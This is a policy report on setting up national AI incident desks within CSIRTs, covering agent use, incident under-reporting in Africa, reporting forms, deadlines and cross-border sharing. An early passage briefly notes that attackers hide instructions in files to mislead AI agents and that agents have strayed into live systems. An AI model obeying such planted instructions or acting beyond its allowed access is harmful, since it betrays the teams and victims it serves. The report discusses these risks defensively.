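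The first objection to relying on AI agents is that an agent may produce a fluent but mistaken account of how an attacker got in, and a beginner is unlikely to notice. The shortage would then shift from people who can read logs to people who can tell when an agent has misread them, whom banks and foreign employers already pay the most to hire. A team that has lost its only senior analyst would be the most tempted to trust an agent, even though it would be the least able to correct the agent's mistakes.

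Junior staff also learn by handling routine cases. If an agent handles all 20,000 reports, the team may have no one ready for promotion in five years. If the agent wrongly dismissed 1% of those reports, it would also turn away 200 people, some of whom would be facing threats or a stalker.

Agents bring new risks. Criminals write many of the emails and files that a response team examines, and they can hide instructions in them to mislead an agent. An agent can also stray into live systems, as in the incidents that CERT-In announced in October 2026. Teams would also be sending victims' records to foreign suppliers, perhaps including the developer whose product they were investigating.

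Agents probably ease the shortage for a team with at least two experienced analysts but hide it in a team with none. National teams do not appear to have published any comparison of their work with and without agents, so each team will have to run its own. A team could give an agent a hundred closed cases with the outcomes removed and have a senior analyst compare its answers with the team's decisions. The sample should include reports in every language the team receives and several cases where the obvious answer was wrong.

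If the agent does well, the team can let it sort and translate reports and search copies of logs. It should have no access to victims' systems, and a person should make every decision to close a case. The team could use the hours saved to call victims back and teach juniors, who should still handle some cases from start to finish without the agent. If a government used the savings to cut junior posts, it would have to hire its next senior analysts from the private sector at private-sector pay.

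## Getting AI incidents reported

Trained analysts can only work on incidents that somebody reports to them, and few AI incidents in Africa reach any public record. According to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026), African cases made up an average of about 1.3% of the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor between February 2020 and July 2026. Their share of the non-profit AI Incident Database was about 4.2%. Yet INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) links AI to 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa in 2025.

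### What the figures count

The two databases count events that became public, and the percentages are shares of all the incidents they hold worldwide. The OECD's monitor collects stories automatically from news outlets. At the time of *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the OECD chose these outlets by web traffic ranking, which favours large international ones. The AI Incident Database has human editors, who also scan African news and fact-checking services. This may be why its African share is three times as large.

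INTERPOL's 55% figure probably means that 20 of the 36 African member countries that answered its survey see AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. The figure adds together 47% for "occasionally" and 8% for "frequently". These labels sound like answers to a question about how often the police see AI, and the percentages fit the number of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and three of 36 is 8%. However, INTERPOL presents the percentages as shares of cases, and its press release says that AI is "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes" (INTERPOL, 2026).

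Even that is partly police guesswork. In the same survey, only 8% of intelligence analysts had advanced AI expertise, and INTERPOL says most frontline officers have no training in recognising AI-generated content. Police may miss a cloned voice, or blame AI for an email that a person wrote.

On that reading, both sets of figures can be right, because the police can see AI-assisted fraud every month without a newspaper reporting any of it. The INTERPOL report covered a year of crime in 36 countries, but the monitor recorded it as a single incident in its African total, under the title *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (OECD, 2026).

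Comparing Africa's share of internet users with its share of recorded AI incidents gives a rough idea of how many incidents are missing. INTERPOL puts Africa's internet users at about 570 million, a little under 10% of the world's. If AI incidents were spread evenly among internet users, Africa would account for the same share of entries. Its share of the AI Incident Database is less than half that, and its share of the OECD's monitor is about a seventh of it. The comparison is rough because Africans who are online may use AI less than people elsewhere, while a bank's model can harm somebody who has never been online. Still, lower use is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the monitor's.

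### Harms that never reach a newspaper

Most African incidents in the databases involve deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda says this is because they are easier to discover. INTERPOL describes a fake video of a well-known Ugandan that promoted an investment scheme and cost victims more than $2 million. The video was easy to discover because thousands of people saw it, the man could deny it, and journalists could write about it.

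A diffuse harm gives them nothing to write about. Suppose a bank's model turns down 12 in every 100 applicants from one district and 10 in every 100 from another, although both groups are equally likely to repay. No applicant can notice this, because each of them sees only one decision. Even a journalist who collected 200 decisions from each district could not show it, because chance alone often produces a gap that size in a small sample. With n applicants from each district and an overall refusal rate p, the standard error of the gap is

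√(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is 0.11 and the gap is 0.02. Statisticians usually want a gap to be at least twice its standard error before they take it seriously. That requires about 2,000 decisions from each district, which only the bank has.

Harms inside institutions also stay hidden. If triage software sends a sick patient home, the patient may never learn that software was involved, and the hospital has little reason to tell anyone. Victims may also keep quiet out of shame. INTERPOL says that, because of the stigma, few people report sexual blackmail, which criminals now carry out with AI-generated images.

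Language makes the problem worse. If a chatbot gives farmers a dangerous pesticide dose in a language with little online text, people may talk about it at the market or on community radio, but a program that searches news websites will not find it. Iradukunda also cites research that found models less safe in such languages. The people whose complaints are least likely to reach a database may therefore get some of the worst advice.

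### How researchers found the Boko Haram case

In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy reported that the armed group Boko Haram had been using several companies' AI models in its operations. She had interviewed 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) covers one attack that her report describes. The editors infer that it happened on 25 November 2024, from a Nigerian news story about an attack that closely matches the former members' account. That story does not mention AI. The editors created the entry on 6 August 2026, more than 20 months after that date.

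Almost all of the delay came before anybody outside the group knew about its use of AI. The OECD's monitor had an entry, *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), within a day of Juelich's report. In 2024 there was nothing for even a better search program to find, so uncovering the case took a researcher who could talk to people who had been there.

Juelich briefed Anthropic and Google before publication, according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. A Google spokesman said the company's experts had reviewed the work and did not think the model's responses were specific or detailed enough to lead to misuse. The former members also named tools from OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, but it is unclear whether Juelich briefed those companies. Most of what the former members described happened before the end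 of 2024, and the developers had released several newer versions by the time of the briefings. An earlier report might have helped them fix the models the group was using.

Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, says in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that the evidence on such cases is scattered. AI companies may notice suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies may have classified reports, and researchers may hear things in interviews that the other two don't know.

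An AI desk can make it easy for researchers, aid workers and journalists to report what they find. It could publish the name and phone number of one contact, accept summaries that leave out interviewees' names, and offer to pass findings to developers the researcher has no contact with. Researchers who work with former fighters will be especially wary of any office close to the security services, so the desk should promise in writing not to ask who their sources are. It would also need to agree with the police in advance on what to pass on when lives are at risk.

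### Making it worthwhile to report

An AI desk can begin with a few hand-picked partners, as some national CSIRTs did, but they should include organisations that receive complaints as well as companies that run AI systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll about faulty products, in which 81% of consumers who had a problem reported it to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. A trader with a frozen account will likewise call the mobile-money company or complain to its agent at the market. The desk could ask the company's call centre for a weekly count of complaints about frozen accounts, and ask a traders' association or legal aid clinic to pass on cases the company did not resolve.

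People who report incidents also need to get something in return. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries where accidents can kill people, and their best example of voluntary reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent it more than two million reports since the 1970s. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator may not use the reports to punish anyone. NASA also regularly sends out information about the hazards described in the reports.

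NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality alone was evidently not enough, and the aviation system also benefited from its founders involving the industry early in the design.

A desk of four people can offer callers something modest but useful in return for their reports. It can give each caller a case number and some advice on the same day, such as whom to ask for a manual review of a frozen account. It can ring back when it closes the case, even if the answer is disappointing. Every three months it can send a single page on the faults it has seen, and how to avoid them, to everyone who reported an incident. The operators will probably value this page most, because it covers problems at their competitors that they would not otherwise hear about.

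### Channels, tickets and categories

For *Incident Response Practices Across National CSIRTs* (2022), Mohd Kassim, Li and Arief surveyed 19 staff at 17 national teams between May and July 2021. All 17 teams accepted reports by email, 13 by telephone, 12 through an online form and one by text message. Mohd Kassim, who works for Malaysia's team, recruited the participants mostly through earlier research and personal contacts. No African team took part, and about half of the teams were European, so the results are weak evidence of what a poor country's team could manage.

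Email suits the people who usually report to a CSIRT, such as a bank's technicians, because they can attach logs, but it does not suit a market trader with a basic phone. An AI desk for mobile money needs to take reports at least by phone, by text message and on a short paper form that the traders' association can collect. Mohd Kassim and colleagues point out that extra channels make it harder to get every report into one system. The desk can avoid this by having its own staff type each call and paper form into the same electronic record as the emails.

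That record need not cost much. All 17 teams used a ticketing system, software that numbers each report and keeps its history. Eight of them used RTIR, a free, open-source program. An AI desk inside a CSIRT could add a separate queue to the CSIRT's existing system. Mohd Kassim and colleagues caution that nobody knows how thoroughly these free tools have been checked or how well they handle every channel.

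Ten of the 17 teams had devised their own incident categories, three used ENISA's, and four did not disclose theirs. One team may therefore file a fraudulent email under "phishing" and another under "fraud", and nobody can then combine or compare their totals. Twelve teams sorted every report by hand, and the other five combined hand sorting with automatic tools. Automating the sorting would not settle what the categories should be. An AI desk can avoid mismatched categories by adopting them from an international list before it opens its first case.

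A desk that uses more than one channel can also estimate how many incidents it never hears about. Suppose that in one year it learns of 40 different incidents from the public and 60 from operators, and that 12 are on both lists. The public reported 12 of the operators' 60 incidents, or a fifth. If the public reports a fifth of all incidents, there were about 200 that year. The two lists together contain 88, so the desk never heard about roughly 112.

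This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than others to be on the second. But a dramatic failure will probably be on both, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out harms that neither customers nor operators can see, like the bank's biased refusals. The desk should treat the result as a minimum and look for hidden bias separately by asking banks for records.

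### Voluntary reports and legal deadlines

The choice between voluntary and mandatory reporting depends partly on whether the government wants to learn from failures or hold somebody responsible for them, two goals that Wei and Heim separate. Few systems manage both, which is further evidence for keeping reporting separate from punishment. In the industries they studied, mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, and voluntary reporting covers the rest.

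There is some evidence that a legal duty to report incidents can reduce harm. In American states that made companies report computer security incidents to the attorney general, complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI law could easily create a similar loophole if it exempted decisions that a person had approved. A bank could then have a clerk approve whatever the model recommended and never report anything. A reporting duty might also have less effect in a country whose regulators rarely take companies to court.

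India has the strictest of the well-known reporting deadlines. CERT-In's directions of 28 April 2022 require service providers, online platforms, data centres, companies and government bodies to report any of 20 types of incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. The list includes ransomware, data leaks, fake mobile apps, break-ins to social media accounts and the attacks on AI systems mentioned earlier. Organisations must also keep their system logs for 180 days. The rules took effect in late June 2022, and small firms had until 25 September to comply.

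Industry associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that six hours was too short and asked for 72. In the first hours of an attack, technicians are trying to stop it and often do not know what the attackers have taken. The associations also complained that the list of reportable incidents included attempts to scan a network for weaknesses, which large companies experience constantly. CERT-In partly addressed these objections in guidance that May. Under the guidance, a company can send what it knows within six hours and the rest later, and the deadline applies mainly to severe or large-scale incidents, data breaches and threats to people's safety.

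It is hard to tell how many companies comply with India's reporting deadline. The government told parliament that CERT-In recorded about 1.40 million incidents in 2021, 1.39 million in 2022, 1.59 million in 2023 and 2.04 million in 2024. The total did not rise in 2022, the year the rule began, but it is a poor measure of compliance because it includes scans and vulnerabilities that CERT-In's own monitoring can detect. CERT-In does not appear to publish the share of companies that meet the deadline, and India's freedom of information law has not applied to it since November 2023.

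The deadline also doesn't help with incidents that nobody notices, such as the intrusions by AI agents in 2026. Faulty models will go unnoticed more often than break-ins, because a company can usually name the hour when it found an intruder, while a fraud-detection model may get slightly worse every week for months.

A country without CERT-In's staff would do better to require less. Its law could make local operators report an AI incident when somebody dies or is seriously injured, or when, say, 100 customers lose access to their money or an essential service for more than a day. A numerical threshold like this makes it clear when the reporting period starts, even if a model's performance declines gradually. The operator would send a short first report within 72 hours, or within a day if lives were still at risk, and add details later. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports like these for severe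 AI incidents, so that officials hear quickly and the company has time to investigate.

Everything else could stay voluntary, including reports from foreign developers, whom the law cannot reach. Wei and Heim argue for collecting near misses because they are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study, 82% of the safety incidents that staff reported did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A small desk could accept near-miss reports only from operators, at least at first, because product complaints from the public might otherwise take up all its time.

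People who fear for their jobs may want to report anonymously, but the desk cannot then call them back to ask what the screen showed. It could keep reporters' names confidential by default and also accept anonymous reports from people who would otherwise not report.

### A one-page form

The OECD has the most developed international list of what to record about an AI incident. Perset and colleagues collected 88 criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, its portal of product recalls and its system for classifying AI. They kept 29, of which ten appeared in at least three sources and 19 added details those ten missed.

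Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was related to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The optional ones include the licence terms, how much autonomy the system had and whether its training data played a part. A market trader could not answer most of these questions, and neither could some operators. The date, country, product name and developer are also optional, although a national desk needs all four. Perset and colleagues expect other reporting forms to make more criteria mandatory where appropriate.

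The ten-field form below covers 14 of the 29 criteria, including all the mandatory ones. The last column shows an invented case in which the secretary of a traders' association phones the desk and an analyst fills in the form during the call.

| Field | OECD criteria | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What happened? | Title; description | Mobile-money accounts frozen at the central market. Traders cannot send or receive money. |
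| 2. When did it start, and what has anyone done about it? | Date; actions taken | Monday 1 March 2027, and still going on two days later. The operator has reopened three accounts by hand. |
| 3. Where? | Country | Central market in the second-largest city. Other markets not known. |
| 4. Who was harmed, and how many? | Affected groups; amount of harm | 41 traders on the association's list. One could not pay for stock and lost two days' sales. |
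| 5. What kind of harm? | Harm type | Economic |
| 6. How serious is it? | Severity | Incident. Review when the operator gives its own total. |
| 7. Which system, who uses it and who made it? | Product; developer or user | The operator's fraud check. Product and developer not known. |
| 8. Why might AI be involved? | Link between the AI system and the incident | Possible direct cause. The operator's agent told two traders that "the computer" had flagged them. |
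| 9. What evidence is there? | Supporting material | Two text messages from the operator, read out over the phone. The association has the list of names. |
| 10. Who is reporting, and what may the desk share? | Submitter information | Association secretary, number on file. The desk may contact the operator but not name the secretary. |

Callers may answer "not known" in any field except the first and the last. A form that required the developer's name would turn away most people harmed by AI, because they cannot find it out. The analyst judges severity and the link to AI, since callers will describe their own case as serious and may blame AI for a clerk's mistake. The question about what the desk may share is an addition to the OECD's list.

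The desk can ask the operator or developer about the other 15 criteria while it handles the case, and leave blank any that nobody can answer. The OECD's list was new in 2025, and Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to test it. A desk could run its own test before opening by asking ten traders and five call-centre workers to report an invented problem over the phone. If a call took more than ten minutes, or analysts recorded the same problem differently, the desk would need to reword the questions.

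After closing the case, the desk could remove the names and submit the case to the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone. The OECD plans to open its monitor to outside reports, and a desk that already uses the OECD's categories would not have to reclassify its cases before submitting them.

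## Exchanging information with peer teams

A fault that harms people in one country may also be harming people in neighbouring countries. Mobile-money companies often operate in several countries, and one that buys a fraud model for its biggest market will probably use it in the others. If Zambia's AI desk works out why the model froze traders' accounts, a short message to Malawi could save the analysts there weeks of work. National CSIRTs have sent each other similar warnings since the early 1990s.

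### How a warning travels

At the Internet Governance Forum in 2023, Koichiro Komiyama of JPCERT/CC described a Korean internet TV box that was easy to attack and popular in Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore as well as Korea, according to Digital Watch's transcript. Members of APCERT, the association of response teams in the Asia-Pacific region, jointly monitor internet traffic. When they see a sudden rise in traffic aimed at such a device, they can tell the teams in the affected countries to look for it.

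To pass on a warning like this, a team needs somebody to send it to. FIRST (2023) requires every team that joins to name two representatives and give an emergency telephone number. If a quarter of analysts leave each year, the chance that a particular person is still there after two years is 0.75², or 56%. If two teams have one contact each, the chance that both are still in place is 32%. With two contacts on each side, the chance that each team still has at least one is 65%. Because departures cluster, the real chance is probably lower. A mailbox and phone number that belong to the team keep working after any resignation, although the person who answers may be someone the caller doesn't know.

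The sender also has to say who else may read the message. Most teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of five labels that FIRST maintains.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from the frozen accounts |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who receive it | The name of a trader who fears the operator |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | The operator's confidential account of the fault |
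| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | Steps a peer team can give its own operators for finding wrongly frozen accounts |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | A note to response teams naming the product and version |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Public advice on asking for a manual review |

The labels have no legal force. FIRST strongly recommends them but does not require its members to use them, and a court could order a team to hand over a message whatever its label. The labels work because other teams will not send RED messages to a team that has leaked one. APCERT's published annual report (2024) carries the CLEAR label. In 2026 FIRST added a set of example cases to help teams choose the right label.

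Many CSIRTs share technical details through MISP, a free program that sends other teams lists of harmful web addresses and file fingerprints that their own software can block. Kaleem Ahmed Usmani of Mauritius said in 2023 that African teams had sharing platforms in different countries but still needed common equipment for monitoring threats.

An AI desk has less use for such a platform, because a biased lending model has no fingerprint to block. It would do better to send the product's name and version, the date the fault began, and a test that reproduces it. For the fraud model, the test could be 50 invented transactions that are clearly innocent but get flagged. A peer team could ask its own operator to run the same 50 and might have an answer within days. If the model passes there, the fault may lie in how the first operator set it up. Email is enough for this while an AI desk has only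 a few cases to share.

### Four associations

FIRST is the largest association and the hardest to enter. It had 566 member teams in March 2021. SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reports more than 820 by January 2026, and later that year there were more than 837 in 115 countries. Most of the teams are in private companies.

A team that wants to join FIRST needs two existing members as sponsors. One sponsor inspects the team, in person or by video call. The visit must also establish that the team will protect other members' information (Ruefle, Rajnovic and colleagues, *FIRST Site Visit Documents Overview*, 2020). The team must reach set scores on 11 SIM3 parameters. For six of them, including its mandate, constituency and authority, it needs documents that its manager has approved. FIRST estimates that the process takes about seven months.

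The regional associations require less paperwork, or at least paperwork that a neighbour can help with. The director of Tonga's team told PICISOC, the Pacific chapter of the Internet Society, that the team joined APCERT with the Australian Cyber Security Centre as its sponsor, and that the sponsorship included a visit to the team. Pakistan's national team joined in early 2026 after APCERT's steering committee approved it, according to ProPakistani's *Pakistan Joins Asia Pacific Cyber Response Network* (2026). Hountomey and colleagues found that AfricaCERT's entry conditions are looser than those of FIRST and APCERT. OIC-CERT, for countries in the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, has six kinds of membership and reserves full membership for national teams.

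| Association | Entry | Cost | Members | What members do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Two sponsors, site visit, 11 SIM3 scores | $2,000 a year in an older flyer | More than 837 teams in 115 countries | Mailing lists, conferences, training, technical working groups |
| APCERT | Sponsor, site visit, committee approval | Hosting the visit, travel to meetings | 33 teams from 24 economies in 2023 | Yearly drill, joint traffic monitoring, annual meeting |
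| AfricaCERT | Looser conditions, with operational and associate status | Travel to meetings | About 26 national teams in 2023, plus other organisations | Training, technical meetings, continental drill |
| OIC-CERT | Full membership for national teams | Travel to meetings | Teams from mainly Islamic countries | Yearly drill that also checks contact points |

The undated flyer from FIRST also mentions an $800 application fee, waived for teams that had taken part in an ITU drill, and financial help for some poorer teams. Membership at the flyer's price would take a tenth of the $20,000 that the eight-person budget set aside for travel and associations. A planner should ask all four secretariats for current charges, though flights and hotels will probably cost more than any fee.

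FIRST's network of trainers ran more than 33 courses in 2025. With British funding, FIRST also helped the national teams of Cameroon and Malawi learn to act on the alerts they receive. In 2026 it began a project with Germany and the West African regional bloc ECOWAS to build trust between countries. An African team that joins only AfricaCERT can still benefit from much of this, because the two associations run events together.

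A desk hosted by a university or civil-society group could find it harder to join FIRST. Serge Droz of FIRST said in 2023 that groups protecting individual users and minorities were largely missing from its membership. He said their security staff sometimes seemed to be just one person, with no time to apply.

### What the drills test

APCERT's yearly drill is the best documented regional exercise. Each team investigates the same staged attack, and organisers check how it responds.

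| Year | Theme | APCERT participants | Guests from OIC-CERT and AfricaCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A supplier attacked through targeted emails | 25 teams from 19 economies | Teams from 2 economies |
| 2025 | Ransomware and generative AI | 24 teams from 18 economies | 3 teams from 2 economies |
| 2026 | Criminal use of remote-management software | 23 teams from 18 economies | 2 teams from 2 economies |

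The two recent attendance figures come from announcements by Taiwan's team, TWCERT/CC (2025) and TWCERT/CC (2026). Attendance has been steady, at roughly three-quarters of the member economies. Vanuatu and Pakistan took part in 2026 but not in 2025, while Bangladesh and Brunei took part only in 2025. Indonesia, New Zealand, Tonga and Vietnam, all listed as APCERT countries in Cybil Portal's *Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team (APCERT)*, took part in neither year. The announcements include no scores or response times, so outsiders cannot tell whether teams are improving.

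The 2025 drill included harmful code that a generative AI tool had produced by accident. This shows that CSIRT associations already rehearse AI incidents, but only those that involve computer security, not problems such as a model refusing loans for unknown reasons.

AfricaCERT's first drill, in 2021, attracted 32 teams from 24 countries, including some from Asia. Singapore has run a drill for Southeast Asian teams every year since 2006. Only the 20th, in October 2025, was held in person, with 36 responders, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTS From ASEAN Member States Gather In Singapore For The First Time* (2025). The organisers planned to hold the 2026 drill online again, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's *ASEAN CERT Incident Drill (ACID)* (2026). Online drills are cheap enough for a small team to join every year, but they give people less chance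 to get to know each other.

An AI desk outside government may be excluded from some drills. At its 2025 Asia-Pacific drill, ITU opened the first day to anyone interested and limited the other three to people nominated by their governments. The simplest way to take part is for the national CSIRT to include someone from the AI desk in its delegation.

### Why some requests get no answer

National teams told Bills and colleagues that handling incidents together and knowing people personally did most to build relationships abroad. People who had trained together called each other afterwards, and over time their teams began to cooperate. Droz sees trust as the main value of face-to-face meetings, because a team that has been hacked has embarrassing secrets to share. The pandemic interrupted such meetings. Masae Toyama of the APCERT secretariat said that the steering committee met in person in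 September 2023 for the first time in four years, and that keeping members in touch had become difficult.

Some teams make no contact abroad until an attack comes from another country, and then get no reply. Bills and colleagues give several reasons. The other team may lack skilled staff or a procedure for foreign requests. It may also have a mandate that covers only government networks, so it cannot act when the attacker is using a private company's server. The team making the request cannot tell which reason applies.

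Membership of an association does not guarantee a reply either. SIM3 sets a minimum expectation that a person will respond to a peer team within two working days, but FIRST requires no minimum score on the parameter that includes it. A team can therefore meet every entry condition without promising to answer within a set time.

In the most recent study, a policy brief published in December 2025, Dominioni and Hinkel interviewed or surveyed staff from AfricaCERT, FIRST, ITU and 12 national teams, including those of Mauritius, South Africa, Sri Lanka and Brunei, between June and August that year. They found that mistrust is a problem within countries and a worse one between them. Staff turnover breaks relationships, and close ties to the security services make foreign teams wary. Some teams treat information as something to trade, or help only once an incident has reached their own country.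 Others want to help but need permission from several ministries first, or have privacy laws that forbid sending the data.

The brief doesn't report how often each problem occurs, and the teams that agreed to talk are probably among the more cooperative. Even so, most of these problems were already in the Software Engineering Institute's 2021 advice, so four more years of drills and training do not seem to have solved them.

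Language also makes contact harder. Many teams have settled on English because technical terms don't always translate. Bills and colleagues give the example of "phishing", which loses its meaning in some languages. Dominioni and Hinkel suggest appointing a multilingual contact for foreign requests. AI translation now makes ordinary emails much easier, but even with accurate translation, two teams can mean different things by "serious incident". This is another reason for an AI desk to use the OECD's categories from the start.

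For AI incidents, a shared language can also be a reason to choose a peer. In 2026, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman's warning that her waters have broken, which can be translated from some local languages as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that misses this emergency in one country will probably miss it wherever people speak the same language. Kenya's analysts would learn more about a chatbot that misunderstands Swahili from Tanzania's analysts than from a team in Europe.

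### Sanctions and politics

Droz also said that FIRST has no members in some countries, probably because of sanctions. FIRST is incorporated in the United States, so American law binds it. In September 2019 it suspended the Chinese company Huawei after the US government restricted exports to the firm. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) called this a blow to the trust that security work depends on. Kaspersky, a Russian company, had an obvious interest in staying a member. In Europe, TF-CSIRT's directory lists the accreditation of RU-CERT, a Russian team founded in 1998, as suspended.

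FIRST suspended Huawei over a trade dispute the company had not caused, and RU-CERT after an invasion its analysts had not ordered. A suspended team loses the mailing lists and much of the contact that comes with membership, but its country's computers stay connected to everyone else's. Supporters of suspension can reply that a team answering to a hostile government might misuse what it learns, and that FIRST must obey the law.

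APCERT has kept rivals together. Toyama said that mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan all take part as separate and equal teams. China, Taiwan and Australia joined both recent drills, and so did Myanmar, whose military leaders are under Western sanctions. Cooperation may be easier for APCERT because it is a voluntary regional group with a secretariat in Japan, and because drills contain no real secrets.

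A country at risk of sanctions should therefore not rely on FIRST alone. Sanctions would probably cut off its access to American AI developers at the same time, which makes a regional association and agreements with individual neighbours more valuable.

### What the AI networks exchange

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Kenya was the only African member, and in February 2026 its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called Kenya the only member from the global South. Members compare methods for testing AI models and run joint tests, one of which was in ten languages, including Swahili. The network's founding statement covers research, testing, guidance and inclusion, but has no arrangement for members to exchange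 incident reports.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI began on 20 February 2026, at India's AI Impact Summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists its founders as research and civil-society organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in India, Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras, and ITS Rio in Brazil. It announced five projects:

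- tests of AI models in more languages;
- a classification of the harms that AI does to women and other groups because of their gender;
- advice for governments on buying AI;
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs;
- a study of whether AI tools serve doctors and nurses well.

Only the classification of gender harms deals with incidents, since the network wants to use it to improve an incident database. It could help a national desk decide how to record a fake sexual video, for instance. The network doesn't connect analysts in different countries during an emergency. The African founder describes similar work in the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), which covers research, university courses and policy advice. The centre is also setting up an African hub on AI safety with the University of Cape Town, and acts as secretariat for a group of officials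 from five African countries, India and Indonesia. That group discusses policy, but its members could be useful contacts.

Southeast Asian leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia had proposed. It plans to work on research, training and common guidance. It does not appear to have a channel for incidents yet, although Southeast Asian CSIRTs have one.

At the launch in India, Ravindran pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and asked them to coordinate. Coordination matters most for small countries, which may have to send the same two or three people to every network.

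### What a desk with four analysts should join

A four-person desk has about 880 working days a year. If it works through the CSIRT associations, it might send two people to a two-day drill and one to a week-long regional meeting, and spend half a day each week on messages from peers. That adds up to 35 days, or 4% of its time. Joining the institutes' network would take more time. An analyst who spent half their time on joint tests would use 110 days, or 12.5% of the desk's total, and would probably be one of its two fully trained people.

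The institutes' network would give a country early knowledge of how models fail and a chance to add its own languages to the tests. These are good reasons for a university or ministry to take part. But the network would not help much when an operator's model locks people out of their money, because its members' role does not include responding to each other's emergencies.

A shared regional desk is the most attractive option in theory, but it would have little authority and would probably be hard to fund. If five neighbouring countries each contributed one analyst, the five could specialise, with a statistician, a lawyer and somebody who can test models. They would spot faults that appear in several countries at once, and a developer might answer a letter on behalf of 100 million people sooner than one from a small state. However, each national desk would lose a quarter of its staff, and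 the shared team would have no power over a bank in any of the five countries. Privacy laws might also stop it from seeing the bank's records. PacCERT closed because its member countries never paid for a shared team, and finance ministers have no new reason to pay for an AI team that answers to several governments.

The CSIRT associations therefore look like the better choice for a country with four analysts. An AI desk inside the national CSIRT can use the team's existing memberships, without a seven-month application. The associations are also longer established: FIRST dates from 1990 and APCERT from 2003, while the oldest of the three AI networks is two years old and has already changed its name. The desk should add written agreements with two or three neighbours that share its languages and mobile-money operators. Each agreement should name two people on each side and commit both teams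 to replying within two working days and holding a short joint exercise every year.

There are serious objections to exchanging AI incident information through CSIRT associations. Their members are security specialists whose mandates often cover only security, so a foreign CSIRT may reject or ignore a question about biased lending. A central bank or data protection authority abroad would then be more useful to contact, and African data protection authorities already have a network. CSIRTs may also value their associations mainly for training and friendship. Neither APCERT nor AfricaCERT appears to have published how many warnings passed between members or how much harm those warnings prevented.

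The objection is strongest for incidents unrelated to security. For those, a peer team can still say who regulates lending in its country and make an introduction, which a CSIRT with good local contacts can do in ten minutes. The 16 surveyed teams rated themselves best at this kind of coordination. The AI desk should record every request it sends abroad, the date of the reply and the reason for any refusal. If most refusals in the first year are because requests fall outside the peer teams' mandates, the desk should spend the second year's travel money on meetings of regulators.

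## Depending on foreign suppliers, from security tools to AI developers

When a fraud model fails, a neighbouring team can tell an AI desk whom to call, but only the company that runs the model can repair it or hand over its records, and that company is usually abroad. National CSIRTs have long depended on outsiders too. Foreign consultants designed many of the teams, foreign companies make much of their software, and foreign non-profits supply much of their information about attacks.

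### Consultants, and Togo's foreign partner

The Lithuanian consultancy NRD Cyber Security has worked on nine national teams, five of them in Africa or Asia, according to *Key pillars for effective CSIRT establishment*, a presentation by Jakstas, who heads its capacity-building work. NRD helped build the teams in Bangladesh, Bhutan and Malawi, modernised Kenya's and assessed Afghanistan's. It also did projects for the central banks of Egypt and Nigeria and for Uganda's bankers' association. Jakstas has personally worked in ten African countries.

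A consultancy with this much experience has seen mistakes that a government setting up its first team has not. The teams in Bangladesh and Bhutan both kept working after World Bank support ended, so a team can continue after its foreign builder's contract ends. But if a consultancy underestimates how many staff a team needs, for example, it may repeat the mistake in every country, and its customers rarely have anyone who could notice.

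Advice also tends to stop too early. Bills and colleagues report that some national teams paid high fees to consultants who left once the team opened, and that some plans were too ambitious for a new team to sustain. A government could hold back a fifth of the consultant's fee to pay for days of advice during the team's first two years.

GFCE's members complained that there were too few ready-made packages and recommended building them for common needs such as incident tracking. They warned that relationships with a country's ministries, regulators and civil society always need tailoring. An AI desk could safely buy a standard tracker, but its mandate should be tailored to the country.

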